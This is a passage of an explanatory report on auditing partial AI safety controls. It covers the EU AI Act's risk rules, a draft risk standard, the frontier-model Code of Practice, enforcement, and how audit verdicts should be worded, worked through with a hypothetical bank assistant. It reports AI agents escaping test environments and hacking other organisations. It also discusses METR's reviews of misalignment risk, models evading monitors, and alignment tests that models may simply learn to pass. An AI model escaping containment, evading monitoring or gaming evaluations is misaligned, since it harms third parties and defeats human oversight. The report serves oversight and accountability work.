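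Paragraph 8 requires thresholds to be set in advance, but only for testing. Paragraph 5 does not oblige the provider to decide what residual risk is acceptable before seeing the results. Paragraph 9 also requires the provider to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, so an average over all customers may not be enough.

### How much reduction the law demands

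The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required providers to reduce risks by design "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, argued that this requirement was unworkable, especially if read narrowly, and would achieve neither a proportionate burden nor trustworthy AI. They preferred European Parliament amendments that took reasonableness into account and let providers weigh costs against benefits. They also wanted regulators and the people affected to have a say in which risks are acceptable, because such judgments depend on values.

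The argument for the stricter wording is that it requires providers to do whatever is possible, so they can't use cost as an excuse and weigh their own money against other people's safety and rights. Taken literally, though, this duty has no limit, because a provider can nearly always reduce risk a little more by making the product less useful. EU law on medical devices also uses "as far as possible", but defines it as reducing risk without worsening the balance of benefits and risks.

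The final text of Article 9 is a compromise. In the clause on design, "technically feasible" replaced "possible", so the limit there is technical. Paragraph 3 restricts the whole article to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce, and paragraph 4 refers to "an appropriate balance" in carrying out the measures.

These clauses can be read together in two ways. In the bank's case, separate data stores would cost 12 times as much as the harm they prevent. On the first reading, the article covers leaks because the bank can reasonably reduce them by masking, and the bank must then reduce them as far as it technically can. On the second, reasonableness applies to each further reduction, so the bank may decide against separate stores once the leaks are acceptable, much as it could under the British ALARP test.

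No court has decided between the two readings, because the high-risk rules don't apply yet. The first seems closer to the text, since paragraph 3 concerns whole risks and not each further reduction. The second fits better with the aim of a proportionate burden. Until a court rules, the bank should record which further reductions were feasible and what each would have cost. It will need only the list of feasible reductions under the first reading, but will also need their costs under the second.

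### Later dates and a standard without risk levels

The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July that amends the Act, postponed them. Its opening recitals explain that technical standards and national assessment arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The new dates, which the Chinese business outlet Yicai attributes to the Commission in an article by 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, are:

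- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside products that already have their own safety rules

The first date also applies to a related duty, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Under that duty, some organisations must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

One of the late standards is prEN 18228, on risk management. Once the EU has cited a European standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it has a *presumption of conformity*, meaning authorities assume the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers. prEN 18228 is still a draft. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a mid-2026 catalogue entry with a sample of the text, lists it as open for comment since 7 May 2026, with publication planned for 30 March 2027. If the standards bodies keep to this plan, providers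 would have about eight months between publication and the first deadline.

The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Suppose the bank allows 10 leaks a year and a rival allows 40. If both follow the procedure, both could claim the presumption of conformity, and a control that left 30 leaks a year would pass at the rival and fail at the bank.

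The draft still constrains them. It has separate sections on the criteria for individual residual risks, the criteria for the overall residual risk, verifying that controls work, and checking whether the controls are complete. It defines an acceptable risk as one accepted in context "based on the current values of society". The rival would therefore have to explain why society accepts 40 leaks, and couldn't just cite its own willingness to take risks.

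The draft's definition of harm also changes what the bank has to count. Harm includes any interference with a fundamental right, even if the person never finds out. In the draft's example, reading someone's data without consent interferes with their privacy whether or not any damage follows, so all 30 leaks count. Damage to property counts only if it can lead to injury or to an interference with fundamental rights, so the bank would have to justify including or excluding each type of mistaken payment.

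A partial mitigation may earn no credit where some rights are concerned. The draft distinguishes *qualified rights*, where the law permits interference under certain conditions, from *absolute rights*, where it never does. If a control prevented 90% of interferences with a qualified right, the remaining 10% could be acceptable, but it is difficult to see how a provider could justify planning for that 10% with an absolute right.

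### A ban that depends on safeguards

Under another ban in the Omnibus regulation, a partial control can make a product lawful. According to 高, the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who haven't consented. Systems intended for this purpose are banned outright. A general image generator is banned only if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

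The European Parliament and Council explain in the twelfth recital that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. An imperfect filter can therefore be enough to make an otherwise banned system legal. The provider must prove the reduction and take corrective measures when users get round the safeguards.

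The recital doesn't specify how large a reduction is sufficient, but it indicates how sophisticated an attack the safeguards must withstand. They must account for foreseeable ways of getting round them "without significant technical modification". Testers would therefore try cleverly worded requests, but a bypass that required retraining the model would probably not count against the provider.

### The Code of Practice for the most capable models

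The Act requires conformity assessment for high-risk systems, not for the general-purpose models on which many systems run. Providers of the most capable models, those with *systemic risk*, must instead assess and reduce that risk. They can show this by following a voluntary code of practice. The relevant part is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Its drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. The bank would not be one of them, but the developer of the model inside its assistant might be.

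Under Measure 4.1, a company that signs the Code sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. For each systemic risk, it defines *tiers*, which are measurable levels based on what a model can do, including at least one that the current model has not reached. The company may also define tiers using risk estimates or the model's tendencies. It may use other criteria where tiers don't suit the risk, but not for the four risks named in the Code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company must explain how its criteria ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

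As with any capability threshold, a filter doesn't move a model to a lower tier if the tier depends only on ability, but it gets credit in other ways. The company must describe the mitigations it would need for each tier, and report how the risk with mitigations in place compares with the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. Bowen and colleagues wanted companies to publish a similar pair of tests, with and without safeguards, but here the full results go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

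Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin that allows for mitigations failing. Suppose a developer accepts a success rate of at most 5% for attempts to get dangerous help from its model. In tests, 3% of attempts succeed with the filter on and 60% with it off. The model seems to pass. But if the filter is bypassed or switched off for 5% of attempts, the overall rate is

0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 60% = 5.85%,

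which is over the limit. To stay within it, the developer would have to keep the filter working for at least 96.5% of attempts. A margin based only on the uncertainty of the 3% would have missed this.

Under Measure 4.2, the company proceeds with developing, releasing or using the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add mitigations, and then identify, analyse and judge the risks again. Adding a filter is therefore not enough to justify a release. The company has to assess the model again with the filter in place, which is also when it would find out if the filter had pushed attackers towards another route.

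Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and gives attempts to trick or retrain the model as examples. This is a tougher standard than the one in the ban on intimate images. The company must also take account of how it releases the model. A filter on the company's own servers can earn credit as a safeguard against most users, but it earns almost none if anyone can download the model and run it without the filter.

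The Code is stricter about substitutes for measures that protect against theft. An appendix lists the security measures, and Measure 6.2 lets a company replace one only with a measure that fully achieves the same objective. Under Measure 7.3, the company must justify the substitution in writing. The US defence scheme has a similar rule for measures that the department judges equally effective.

Under the objective, each company must say which attackers its security is meant to stop. These must include outside groups of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend, but no existing access. An assessor can test a partial control against that description. A model is exempt from the security measures if it is less capable than one anybody can already download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

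Measure 7.2 requires the company to submit a written justification to the AI Office before releasing a model. This report explains why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and how the company decided to proceed. It must also name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. For a filter, one such condition might be a published method that gets more than 5% of dangerous requests through. The report resembles a safety case that lists some defeaters in advance. The company must update it if one of the conditions occurs, and for its most capable models it generally does so at least every six months anyway.

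The Code and the draft standard use "state of the art" in different senses, which affects the controls a provider is expected to have. In the draft standard it means generally accepted good practice, which doesn't necessarily include experimental research. In the Code it means the forefront of research, beyond best practice. The bank could therefore reject a promising but unproven filter more easily than its model's developer could.

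### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes the subjects as cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) puts the number of companies in the dozens.

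On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said publicly that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The most serious matter involves AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic that broke out of test environments during the summer and hacked other organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. The Commission asked both companies for details in October. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

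On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has therefore not yet ruled publicly on whether either company's safeguards were good enough.

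The European Commission may not have the power to check conformity here, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. In *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews asks whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers extend. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

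A test environment is a partial control, since it contains most models most of the time. If the Commission investigates, it will have to consider how much protection the companies expected from the test environment and what evidence they had. Measure 4.2 of the Code covers developing and using a model as well as releasing it, so a company that follows the Code should have answered those questions before the tests began.

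Enforcement for high-risk systems will depend largely on national authorities, many of which were behind schedule. According to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single point of contact by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

### Providers that set their own pass mark

Both the draft standard and the Code let the company under assessment choose the limit. The bank could have made its present assistant pass by choosing looser limits, so critics can fairly question the value of such a verdict.

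Defenders can reply that the company must set its criteria in advance and justify them. This is a good answer to the concern that a company could invent a limit to fit its results, but the rules only partly support it. Article 9 requires companies to set test thresholds in advance, though it does not specify when they must set the acceptable residual risk.

The Code is more specific. A company must confirm its safety framework, which contains the criteria, within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. The two-week deadline alone would offer little protection, because the company will have done most of its testing by then. The company can still revise its framework afterwards, and so change its pass mark after seeing the results. If it does, it must record how and why, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy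 of the updated framework within five business days.

Committing to a limit in advance doesn't help if the limit was too generous from the start. Only the written justification can expose that, and only if a competent reader can check the facts behind it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three organisations and supporters including the AI researcher Stuart Russell point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They urge the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including the results of model evaluations. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter had already called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit.

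Lawmakers could remove the problem by setting the limits themselves. That would be difficult for a law that covers everything from recruitment software to medical devices, because a single figure would be too strict for some products and too lax for others. Setting limits is more realistic for frontier models, where the Code already names four risks that every signatory must assess. The AI Office receives all the signatories' criteria for those risks, so it could compare them and question any company whose limit is much looser than the rest. The comparison would not reveal whether all the limits were too loose, so the Office would need a limit of its own to check that.

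## Writing the conclusion of an audit

Most people who rely on an audit see the auditor's report but never the test results or the safety case behind it, and many read only the verdict. The report therefore has to make clear what each partial control achieved and how much risk it left.

### What goes into the report

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which independent experts with access to confidential information check the leading AI companies. Every audit report would follow a standard structure covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Where controls are partial, the auditor should also state the residual risk for each sub-risk, the credit given to each control, and the conditions under which the conclusion stops applying.

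The scope has to identify the exact version the auditor examined. In March 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic revised the report along the way, so METR reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions separately. It promised a further review if the public version contained changes that affected METR's opinions. The scope should also give the dates covered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with the four weeks it covers. The bank's auditor would name the version of the assistant, the model inside it, the version of the filter and the weeks of testing.

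Exclusions need as much care, because readers tend to assume that a risk nobody mentions is small. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover intentional misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. The bank's list includes no social effects. Its auditor can leave them out, but should write that nobody assessed them.

Brundage and colleagues also warn against *abstraction errors*, in which an auditor examines one part of a system and draws a conclusion about the whole. An auditor who tested only the bank's filter could credit it with blocking one route to fraud, but could not conclude that the assistant passes.

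For each control, the auditor should print the company's claim next to the credit given and explain any difference. The bank claims that its filter prevents 20 frauds a year. If 90% of the blocked fraudsters succeed by another route, the filter prevents only 2. A reader who saw only the lower figure might conclude that the filter doesn't work, even though it blocks all the attempts it was designed to stop.

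Public versions of an audit's conclusion often omit the evidence. Homewood and colleagues list several options for disclosure, from none to a detailed report with follow-up actions. In their least demanding package, the company only acknowledges that a review took place, so outsiders learn nothing about any control. In the most demanding, the company publishes a summary and gives key stakeholders the detailed results in private.

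An auditor who has to leave evidence out can still tell readers how much the conclusion depends on it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also disclosed that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers know they have to trust METR's judgment as well as its facts.

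### Compliance, adequacy and the quality of the argument

Homewood and colleagues separate two questions that a single verdict can easily merge. A compliance review checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, while an adequacy review checks whether the framework, as the company applies it, is enough for the risks. Suppose the bank's policy requires a confirmation step, a fraud filter and a monthly meeting about leaks. The bank does all three and has 30 leaks a year, so it complies, but its controls are inadequate. Another bank that skips two of the meetings and has 2 leaks a year breaks its policy, but its customers are safer.

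A partial control can pass a compliance check much more easily than a safety check, because a policy usually requires a company to have the control but seldom sets how well it must work. An auditor could truthfully write "the bank's controls comply with its policy", and many readers would take it to mean that the assistant is safe. Homewood and colleagues mention a false sense of security among the dangers of inaccurate reviews. An accurate review can also create one if its title and first sentence don't make clear whether it assesses compliance or safety.

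Auditors can also find that a company is right about its risk but may have misjudged whether it has crossed its own threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Reporting only the low risk would have left out this possibility, which would have alarmed readers more than METR thought the risk justified if it had been reported alone.

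Whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion is another separate question. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked that AI could speed up AI research considerably before automating it fully.

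On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because, since the model's release, METR's own tests had indicated that the model couldn't do such research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of those fields. If METR had written only "agree", it would have credited Anthropic's argument with a result that came from other evidence.

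Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's claims and to compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Unless one of those standards includes a limit on risk, an auditor could do all of this without finding out whether 30 leaks are too many.

### Stating how much the auditor checked

Two auditors can give the same verdict after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) to show this difference.

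| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and judges mainly the properties of a particular system | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
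| AAL-3 | Takes fewer of the company's assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out deception by the company that would materially affect the findings | Not yet feasible |

The level describes the audit, not the system, so a system that passes at AAL-1 can be safer than one that fails at AAL-2. For a partial control, the level shows how much of the credit depends on trusting the company. Two auditors of the bank might both arrive at 90%, for example. At a low level, the auditor might take the result of the payment trial from the bank and check the arithmetic. At a higher level, the auditor would recruit the customers, run the trial and look for unfavourable trials that the bank had left out.

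One level for a whole audit can be too coarse, since the auditor may have run the payment trial independently but taken the number of leaks from the bank's records. Stating the source of the evidence next to each sub-risk would be more informative, and Homewood and colleagues' classification of sources is useful for this. If the rule is that bank staff review large transfers, *structural* information, such as a published policy, would show that the bank intends to have reviews. *Procedural* information, such as internal instructions, would show how it plans to carry them out. The auditor needs *operational* information, for instance from interviews, to learn whether staff do the reviews, and *technical* information from the monitoring system to learn what the reviews catch. A control known only from a policy document should get no credit for reducing risk.

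Accountants word their conclusions to show how much checking they did. When they give *reasonable assurance*, they state that in their opinion a claim is correct in all material respects. When they have done less work and give *limited assurance*, they state only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the claim is wrong. The weaker form suits a filter that survived a week of fixed attacks. Using it for a filter that nobody attacked would be a mistake, because nothing could have come to the auditor's attention.

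### The forms a verdict can take

An auditor who finds the evidence or the system incomplete can give a verdict other than pass or fail. The table adapts the verdicts used by financial and management-system auditors to safety goals.

| Verdict | Meaning | When it suits a partial control |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The system meets the goal | Every risk is within its limit, with the safety margin included |
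| Qualified | The system meets the goal, except on a stated point | The exception can't push any risk over its limit |
| Conditional | The system meets the goal if the company makes certain fixes by a date | The risk is acceptable while the company makes them |
| Restricted | The system meets the goal for a narrower use | The company can remove the use that carries the excess risk |
| Fail | The system does not meet the goal | A risk is over its limit |
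| No conclusion | The evidence doesn't settle the question | Nobody has measured the control well enough |

Under ISA 705, an international auditing standard, a financial auditor's opinion depends on whether a problem is *material*, meaning large enough to influence readers' decisions, and whether it is *pervasive*, which roughly means that it affects the accounts as a whole. If an error is material but confined to one part, the auditor gives a *qualified opinion*, stating that the accounts are fair "except for" that part. If the error is also pervasive, the auditor gives an *adverse opinion*. When evidence is missing, the auditor qualifies the opinion if the possible effects are material but confined, and declines to give one (a *disclaimer of opinion*) if they could also be pervasive.

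These rules don't transfer neatly to safety. An investor who reads that a company has overvalued its stock of goods can still use the rest of the accounts, but the bank's customers can't set the leaks aside. The bank's goal includes a limit on leaks, so the assistant has failed, even though "The assistant meets its goal except for leaks" sounds like a pass with a minor reservation. An auditor should use a qualified verdict only when the exception can't change the answer. For example, the auditor may have been unable to check 2 of the 4 mistaken payments expected each year. Even if the bank had underestimated those 2 by a factor of three, the total would be 8, still within the limit of 10.

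Auditors of management systems, such as a company's procedures for quality or information security, follow stricter rules about unfinished work. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify these systems, a *major nonconformity* affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results. The certifier must verify that the company has corrected it before granting a certificate. If the certifier can't do so within six months of the main audit, it must repeat that audit. For a *minor nonconformity*, the certifier only needs to accept the company's plan for correcting it. Several minor nonconformities with a common cause can together count as major. The US defence scheme makes a similar distinction, since the gaps it lets contractors defer are mostly worth one point.

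A partial control that leaves a risk over its limit resembles a major nonconformity, because the remaining harm continues while the company works on a fix. Suppose the auditor gave the bank 180 days to fix its leaks and let the assistant run in the meantime. At 30 leaks a year, customers would suffer about 15, which is more than the bank allows in a whole year. The auditor could set conditions, but the bank would have to meet them before the release. A deadline after the release would be reasonable for something like an incomplete record of who approved the filter's settings.

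Restricting the use can take effect at once, so it is attractive when a control can't be improved quickly. But the restriction has to remove the harmful use, for example by giving customers a version of the assistant that can't read private data. A notice asking customers not to ask about private data isn't enough. The auditor also has to test the restricted version, because customers may use it differently.

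An auditor who reaches a verdict of "no conclusion" should state which of two causes applies. The company may have withheld evidence, which it can fix by handing the evidence over, or nobody may know how to produce the evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that much of the discussion about auditing AI companies is premature for the second reason. In her view, companies don't make structured, standard claims about safety that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Good results on tests of alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended) may mean only that training has taught the model to do well on those tests.

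Cotra's objection is much stronger for loss of control than for the bank's mistaken payments, which testers can count. The objection suggests that auditors of frontier models should often decline to conclude. In finance, a disclaimer of opinion hurts a company because lenders and investors want a clean opinion. An AI developer may suffer no such consequence, and could come to prefer an inconclusive audit to a failed one. Whoever uses the audit report should therefore decide in advance that a model can't be released on an inconclusive audit if the possible harm is severe.

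### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered its models as of 15 July. The most capable were Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

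Anthropic gave several separate reasons for thinking the risk low. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others concern alignment, including the claim that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. A third group concerns mitigation, where Anthropic expressed less confidence in its controls in the case where it would need them most. It called catastrophic harm from known misalignment "likely to be mitigated", but harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

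Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods in use would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

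A headline such as "METR agrees that risk is low" would be accurate, but it would credit Anthropic's monitoring and training with a result that METR attributed mostly to limited model ability. Limited ability isn't a control, so the developer passes without its safeguards getting credit for the result.

The reason matters most when the next model arrives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe requires a model that is able to cause one undetected, that tries to, and that gets past the company's controls:

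risk = chance it is able × chance it tries × chance the controls fail

If a model has a 2% chance of being able to cause a given harm, a 10% chance of trying if it is able, and a 50% chance of getting past the controls if it tries, the risk is 0.1%. If the next model has a 60% chance of being able, with the same training and controls, the risk is 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 3%, which is thirty times higher. The last factor would probably rise too, because a more capable model is better at avoiding monitors. If the low risk had come from controls that failed only 1% of the time against any model, the same jump in ability would have mattered far less.

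Two of the limitations Anthropic lists would undo a pass that depends on what a model can't do. The models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. METR's agreement about Claude Opus 4.6 in May had also depended on what the model couldn't do, though it concerned a different danger. Neither agreement gives much reassurance about a more capable successor.

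An auditor can reasonably pass a model because of what it can't do. Testers can often measure ability more directly than intentions, so inability may be the best-supported reason available, and it is sufficient for the model in question. The auditor only has to say that the reason applies to that model. If the conclusion reads "Risk is low because these models can't yet do the necessary things" rather than just "risk is low", the board will know to watch for models that can.

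Jurkovic and colleagues also described their review as relatively lightweight and said they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. Its comments led to minor changes in wording and method but didn't change the conclusions. METR expects different terms in future. Five days before the review, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's, and that it could require narrow redactions of their reports but couldn't veto them.

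### When credit expires

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies change their models and software, and users change their behaviour. They want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding and to treat the finding as automatically withdrawn when an important assumption fails. Slow-moving matters such as governance would get thorough periodic reviews, with an extra review after a new release or a serious incident. Software would monitor settings and behaviour that change quickly.

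A fixed date alone is a poor substitute. Management-system certificates typically last three years, with a check at least once a year, which suits procedures that change slowly. The bank could replace the model inside its assistant the week after such a check. But if every small update cancelled the whole report, the bank would seldom have a valid one. It is more practical to let the credit for each control expire separately and recalculate the risk without it:

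- Credit for the confirmation step would lapse if the bank redesigned the payment screen, or if spot checks found that customers missed more than a quarter of mistakes.
- Credit for the filter would lapse with any change to the filter or the model, or if somebody published a way past it.
- Credit for removing access to private data would last until the bank restored the access.

A company can also define in advance which changes to a model will leave the audit's conclusion valid. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes Anthropic's argument that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would apply to future models within a specified scope. This avoids repeating the audit for a trivial update, provided that the scope limits changes to whatever justified the pass. If a model passed because its abilities were limited, the scope should set a ceiling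 on ability.

METR (2026) reported in June that, for risks from misalignment, periodic assessments of a whole company appear much more promising than assessments of a single model at its public release. An auditor on a periodic schedule would also catch changes to models that a company uses only internally, such as Model 2.

An incident count can also serve as a trigger if the auditor chooses the threshold carefully. Suppose the auditor had accepted the estimate of 10 frauds a year, or 2.5 a quarter. If frauds happen independently, the chance of 6 or more in one quarter is only about 4% at that rate, but about 70% at 28 a year. Six frauds in a quarter would therefore be a sensible point to withdraw the filter's credit. A threshold of three would be reached in nearly half of all quarters even if the estimate were right.

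### The bank's report

The auditor can now fill in the report on the assistant as it stands, with both controls and access to private data.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | One named version of the assistant, with its model, confirmation step and filter |
| Exclusions | Harm from behaviour the bank intended, and social effects |
| Compliance | The bank set its limits before testing and applied them |
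| A: mistaken payments | 4 a year, limit 10 |
| B: leaks | 30 a year, limit 10 |
| C: frauds | 10 a year if blocked fraudsters give up, 28 if 90% succeed by another route; limit 10 |
| Total | 44 or 62 a year, limit 20 |
| Credit for the confirmation step | 36 mistaken payments a year, for mistakes the assistant makes |
| Credit for the filter | 2 frauds a year; the bank claims 20 but hasn't tested whether fraudsters switch |
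| Assurance | The auditor checked the data from the payment trial and took the number of events without controls from the bank |
| Verdict | Fail |
| Conditions | No release until every risk is within its limit |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or earlier for any control that changes |

The bank then removes the assistant's access to private data. The assistant can still pay bills but can no longer answer questions about past transactions. The auditor confirms that the assistant can't reach the data through any log or connected tool, so B falls from 30 to 0. If blocked fraudsters give up, 4 + 0 + 10 = 14 events remain, and the assistant is within all its limits. If 90% of them succeed by another route, 4 + 0 + 28 = 32 remain, and the assistant exceeds its limits on both frauds and the total.

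The bank would like the auditor to use the figure of 14. The limit on the total leaves room for some of the blocked frauds to come back, since the total would reach 20 only if 30% of them did, but the limit on frauds leaves no room for any.

The auditor can conclude that the assistant fails whether or not fraudsters switch, although nobody has measured how many do. The bank decided to allow for risks 1.5 times as high as its estimates. Even if no fraudster switches, this margin gives 10 × 1.5 = 15 frauds and 14 × 1.5 = 21 events in total, both over their limits.

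Letting the assistant run while the bank works on the frauds would be no better than it was for the leaks. At 28 frauds a year, customers would suffer about 14 in 180 days. The bank's best option is to close the two remaining routes before release, so that blocked fraudsters have nowhere else to go. To leave room for the margin, the estimate for frauds then has to be 6 a year or fewer. The auditor could defend this verdict:

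> This version of the assistant, which has no access to private data, does not yet meet the bank's safety goal. We expect 4 mistaken payments a year, within the limit of 10, because customers stop nine in ten of the assistant's mistakes. We expect no leaks, because the assistant cannot reach the data, but the bank has no control that would prevent leaks if it restored access. The bank has not shown that frauds stay within their limit of 10. We expect between 10 and 28 a year, depending on how many blocked fraudsters find another route, and even the lower figure leaves no safety margin. The bank may release this version after it closes the two remaining fraud routes, and after testers who can adapt their attacks and choose any route find that frauds are likely to number 6 a year or fewer. We did not assess social effects or harm from behaviour the bank intended. These findings lapse after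 12 months, or sooner if the bank restores access to private data, if it changes the model, the filter or the payment screen, or if use grows by more than 20%.
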